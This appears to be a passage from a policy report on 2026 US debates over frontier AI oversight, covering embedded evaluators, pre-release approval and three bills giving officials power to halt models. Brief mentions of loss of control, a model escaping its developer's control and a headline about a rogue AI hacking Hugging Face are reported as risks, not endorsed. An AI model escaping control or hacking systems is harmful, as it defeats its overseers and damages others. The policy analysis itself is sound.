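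Secrecy matters more because the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors, who could come from centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation considers the extra time and cost manageable, though a second assessment would have to fit into the same 30 days.

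*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the broader complaint that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and Britain's AISI also test models, but both generally need a company's consent to see a model before its release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

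In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each one's work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

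These arrangements put evaluators where Taylor wanted them, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold from the public. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

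METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

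According to Mowshowitz, Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

The bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison work for the state, which can order a bank to change what it is doing. But METR cannot order Anthropic to stop, and its staff could conclude that a model is dangerous without the officials who have the power to act ever seeing the evidence.

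## Should the release of a powerful model require government approval?

An American company does not need permission to release an AI model. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as drugs are. The White House soon backed away, and the order President Trump signed in June ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the export controls on Anthropic's models showed that officials could stop a release anyway. Since then people have argued about whether to require approval and what law should govern the government's power to stop a release.

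### The case for compulsory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. Cars are a weak example compared with medicines and reactors, because American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards.

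Under Sexton's plan, a company could not release a frontier model in the United States until independent evaluators had determined whether it was safe to release. The organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get the model first. A decision to block a model would have a time limit, and officials could reverse it. Evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies but publish as much of their reasoning as they could.

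Sexton suggests two candidates for the vetting. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could easily use classified information, but government agencies can be slow and the White House could pressure CAISI. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, might be quicker and harder for politicians to influence. But the AI companies would pay them, so they might approve models without proper scrutiny. Either way, he wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

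He doesn't list what a company would have to submit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to drug law on this point. According to CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*, developers of high-risk models would send safety data to the Department of Energy, which would evaluate each system before deployment.

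The standard of safety is harder to settle. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and works for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Sexton wants vetting to ensure that a model cannot be used to cause catastrophe. If officials read that literally, perhaps no very capable model could pass. He also speaks of checking for sufficient guardrails, which is more workable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, sets a standard closer to the one for medicines. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company has reduced the danger enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to estimate the benefits of a tool that millions of people might use for different things, and weigh them against a small probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure.

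Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also asked Congress in June to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, loss of control, or AI that speeds up AI development.

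David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a regulated industry can thrive and still offer its customers less than it would without the regulation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug amendments of 1962 had deprived patients of many useful new medicines.

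### The case against pre-approval

Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, before Trump signed the June order. He accepts that models such as Mythos pose a real hacking risk, but argues that comparing them to drugs is a mistake. A drug acts directly on the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or a book. The United States has long refused to require approval before publication, and instead punishes fraud or defamation afterwards. Even the narrow rule that former security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

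Castro's comparison with publishing fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that breaks into another company's computers. Punishment afterwards is enough only if the harm is small enough for someone to repair or compensate. The comparison is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers do publish something, but nobody can take those models back once they are released.

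Castro's second argument is that government approval would take too long. Companies develop models in months, while by his figures the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Nobody is proposing to spend years on each model, and the June order allows 30 days, but an agency can miss a legal deadline. The 1938 drug law addressed this problem by letting a company sell a drug if officials had not responded within 60 days. A similar rule for AI would protect companies from delays, but it would also allow the release of any model that the reviewer had not finished checking in time.

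Opponents of approval can also point out that there is no agreed test for proving that a model is safe. Because a model's failure to do something dangerous in a test proves little, a regulator might approve almost nothing if it required proof of safety, or almost everything if it required only an absence of bad results.

Castro also expects approval to become political. If companies had needed permission during Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, he writes, the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Within weeks the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's two newest models, though no law required approval. Sexton draws the opposite lesson from the shutdown and wants a law that makes officials treat every company alike. He asks whether they would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, after a similar phone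 call.

Castro's alternative to approval is to give CAISI more money, keep its partnerships with developers voluntary, and repair the insecure software that attackers already exploit without AI. He and Sexton both want a larger budget for CAISI but disagree about whether it should have the power to block a release.

### Preparing to regulate without doing it yet

Winter and Bullock call their position "radical optionality". They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some governance, though nobody yet knows what kind would be best. They also assume that competent institutions take a long time to build. A government that shares these assumptions should start building those institutions now and hold off on restrictive rules.

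Winter and Bullock oppose leaving the matter to the market, because competition pushes companies to move fast and other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. They also oppose strict, early precautionary rules, which might drive developers to countries with less oversight. Legislators who are uncertain about the risks would also have little idea of what to restrict. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They also want the government to improve its ability to test models before deployment, including through compulsory tests. They think the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would pay most of the cost. That is plausible for reporting and whistleblowing, but less so for compulsory tests when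 a company is about to release its model.

Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier choices. He thought laws written too soon would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers, so in 2025 the company backed transparency laws, which could produce evidence to guide more precise laws later. By the following June, it was asking for the government to have the power to block models.

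Under a policy of waiting, someone still has to decide when to regulate. Winter and Bullock would regulate if the need becomes clear, but evidence about AI risks is often unclear until harm has happened. The June export controls also suggest that a reserve power needs rules about when and how officials can use it, and legislators have to write those rules beforehand.

A new federal law can also take options away from states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would have overridden so many state laws.

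### Putting resilience first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different priority in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

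Resilience has an advantage over any approval system because repaired software resists an attacker whichever model the attacker uses. An American regulator cannot block the release of a Chinese open-weight model, and one with hacking skills similar to Mythos 5's was free to download within five months. Half of the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers resilience measures, which would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

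The weakness of this approach is that organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues describe. If a hospital takes years to change how it works, it will also take years to replace its old computer systems, while a criminal can start using a new model without having to persuade an organisation to adopt it. Resilience and a delay before release may therefore work better together than either does alone, as in Anthropic's restricted preview of Mythos.

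### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects mainly to who controls model releases. It argues that President Trump has in effect taken control of which frontier models are released, when, and who gets them early, with no explicit authority from Congress and almost no public record. After what happened to Anthropic, the think tank considers the government's review voluntary in name only.

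It gives examples of what secrecy would allow. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" shortly before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells people about politics. None of this is known to have happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

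The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to block a release, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority an official relied on.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations of the left and right asking the White House to publish its review framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows what the examiners look for can prepare for it. Publishing the framework would remove much of this advantage.

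### Three bills on stopping a model

By late 2026 Congress had several proposals that could put such a power into law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft, which Politico published in October.

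| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what proof | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary one is enough at first | A decision that the system can cause catastrophic harm | Evidence that persuades the judge of a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
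| For how long | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The sponsors' announcement gives no limit | Press accounts give no limit |

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out the procedure in most detail. The commerce secretary can order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model. The act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

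The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing, but also chooses who runs it. No court can intervene before the secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A judge can then overturn that order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company could therefore wait 45 days before any judge looked at its case. The first two orders together could last 135 days (45 + 90). Sebastian Raschka found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by less than that, 93 days. The secretary could then renew the order as often as the facts supported a new finding.

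The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June letter on those grounds. An official who cited another reason, such as ordinary export policy, might still be able to bypass the procedure.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models already in use. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The government could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, so it would have the measured response that was missing in June. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the fine for defying an emergency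 shutdown at up to $20 million a day. The bill addresses the worry that a company might be unable to stop its own model, but not the worry that the government might abuse its power. The Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, as The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out.

Anthropic's draft gives officials the least power. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin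 of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing an order.

Two of the bills rely on outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license them, and they would report on the largest developers at least every six months. Anthropic's draft would only require them to register and would let them vouch for their own competence. Charlie Bullock expects that companies would then choose whoever offered the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft also would not let the department set standards for evaluators later, and it would override the state laws that might have filled the gap.

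Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be guarded against abuse, and compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replies that an unsafe workplace is an ordinary danger, while some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

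The draft's critics have the stronger argument on speed, though the company's fear is understandable after June. A judge can act within hours when the facts are clear, but the department would have to make a detailed technical case about a system that its opponent built and understands far better. None of the past summer's AI incidents appears to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), so officials would have had to persuade the judge that something much worse was about to happen.

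None of the three would require government approval before release. A company could release its model unless an official acted to stop it, and Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in a House committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill. Bot Mutiny reports that Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the Senate bill to give the government a larger role in reviewing models.

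### How much have rules delayed releases so far?

The best evidence comes from Europe, where companies have sometimes released models later than in the United States, or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

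GovAI, a research organisation, used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of the 68 cases. It attributed 56 of them, or 82%, mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. This law affected products that handle images, sound or video more than text products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months covered by the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

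The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model of the day. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU had to wait once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European software developers could use that model from the start. Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Britain or the EU. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the larger obstacle for Europeans.

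These results partly support Castro, because they show that companies hold products back when the law is uncertain or costly to follow. But they concern privacy law, which was not written to make companies wait for official approval. They also compare Europe with the United States, so they miss any delay that affected both. Like a count of delayed drugs, the study cannot include models that companies never built because of the rules. A compulsory safety review might cause much longer delays than privacy law did, or shorter ones if it had a firm deadline and clear criteria.

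### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Castro argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models whatever Washington does, so an approval requirement would burden American companies more than their foreign competitors, and determined criminals would use a foreign model. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI has warned that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

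Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. It rests on three assumptions that Abiri disputes. A lead gained by skipping safety rules may not last, because AI abilities spread quickly. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules may reduce uncertainty and attract investment rather than slow companies down. And a faster race may not make a country safer, because it also gives more people access to tools for hacking and biological weapons.

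Abiri's point about short leads can support either side. If a country is only three months ahead, skipping a review will not secure lasting dominance, but a 30-day delay would use up a third of the lead. The claim that rules help innovation rests largely on studies of environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI, and GovAI's findings are some evidence against it. The security argument is stronger, since weapons that spread from an American model would threaten Americans too.

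Delaying a model's release is different from delaying progress, though both sides tend to treat them as the same. A company waiting for approval loses sales, but it can keep using its model to build the next one, so the country's technical lead need not shrink. Rivals also cannot train their own models on the new model's answers until it is released. An order to stop development or internal use, which the FRONTIER Act allows, would reduce the country's lead much more. The rivalry argument is therefore much weaker against a short review before release than against a halt to research.

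### Where the sides really differ

Some of the disagreement depends on whether a government can undo a release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, which suggests that for a model on a company's own servers, a power to withdraw it may achieve most of what approval would. That power is less reassuring if the model could do permanent damage in its first three days on sale. For open weights, withdrawal accomplishes very little. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and those who knowingly act with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The case for approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but so is Castro's objection about free publication.

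The quality of the tests matters just as much. If examiners could reliably recognise a dangerous model within a week, approval would be a small burden and most of Castro's complaint about delay would disappear. With current tests, many results will be inconclusive, and the law has to determine what happens then. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market because the evidence was poor, whereas under all three American proposals a model would stay on sale if the evidence was poor. Winter and Bullock would spend money on better tests before choosing between these defaults, which makes sense if there is time.

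Better tests would not settle how far to trust the state, because officials can ignore a test or use it as an excuse. Sexton, Castro and the Center for American Progress all cite the government's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. Sexton concludes that the law should require officials to base their decisions on evidence, while Castro concludes that officials should have no power to approve releases. The Center for American Progress would let them act, but only in public and subject to court review. People who fear a reckless company more than a vindictive president will accept a faster procedure with fewer checks. Mowshowitz takes that side in the debate over Anthropic's draft, though he also considers abuse a serious danger.
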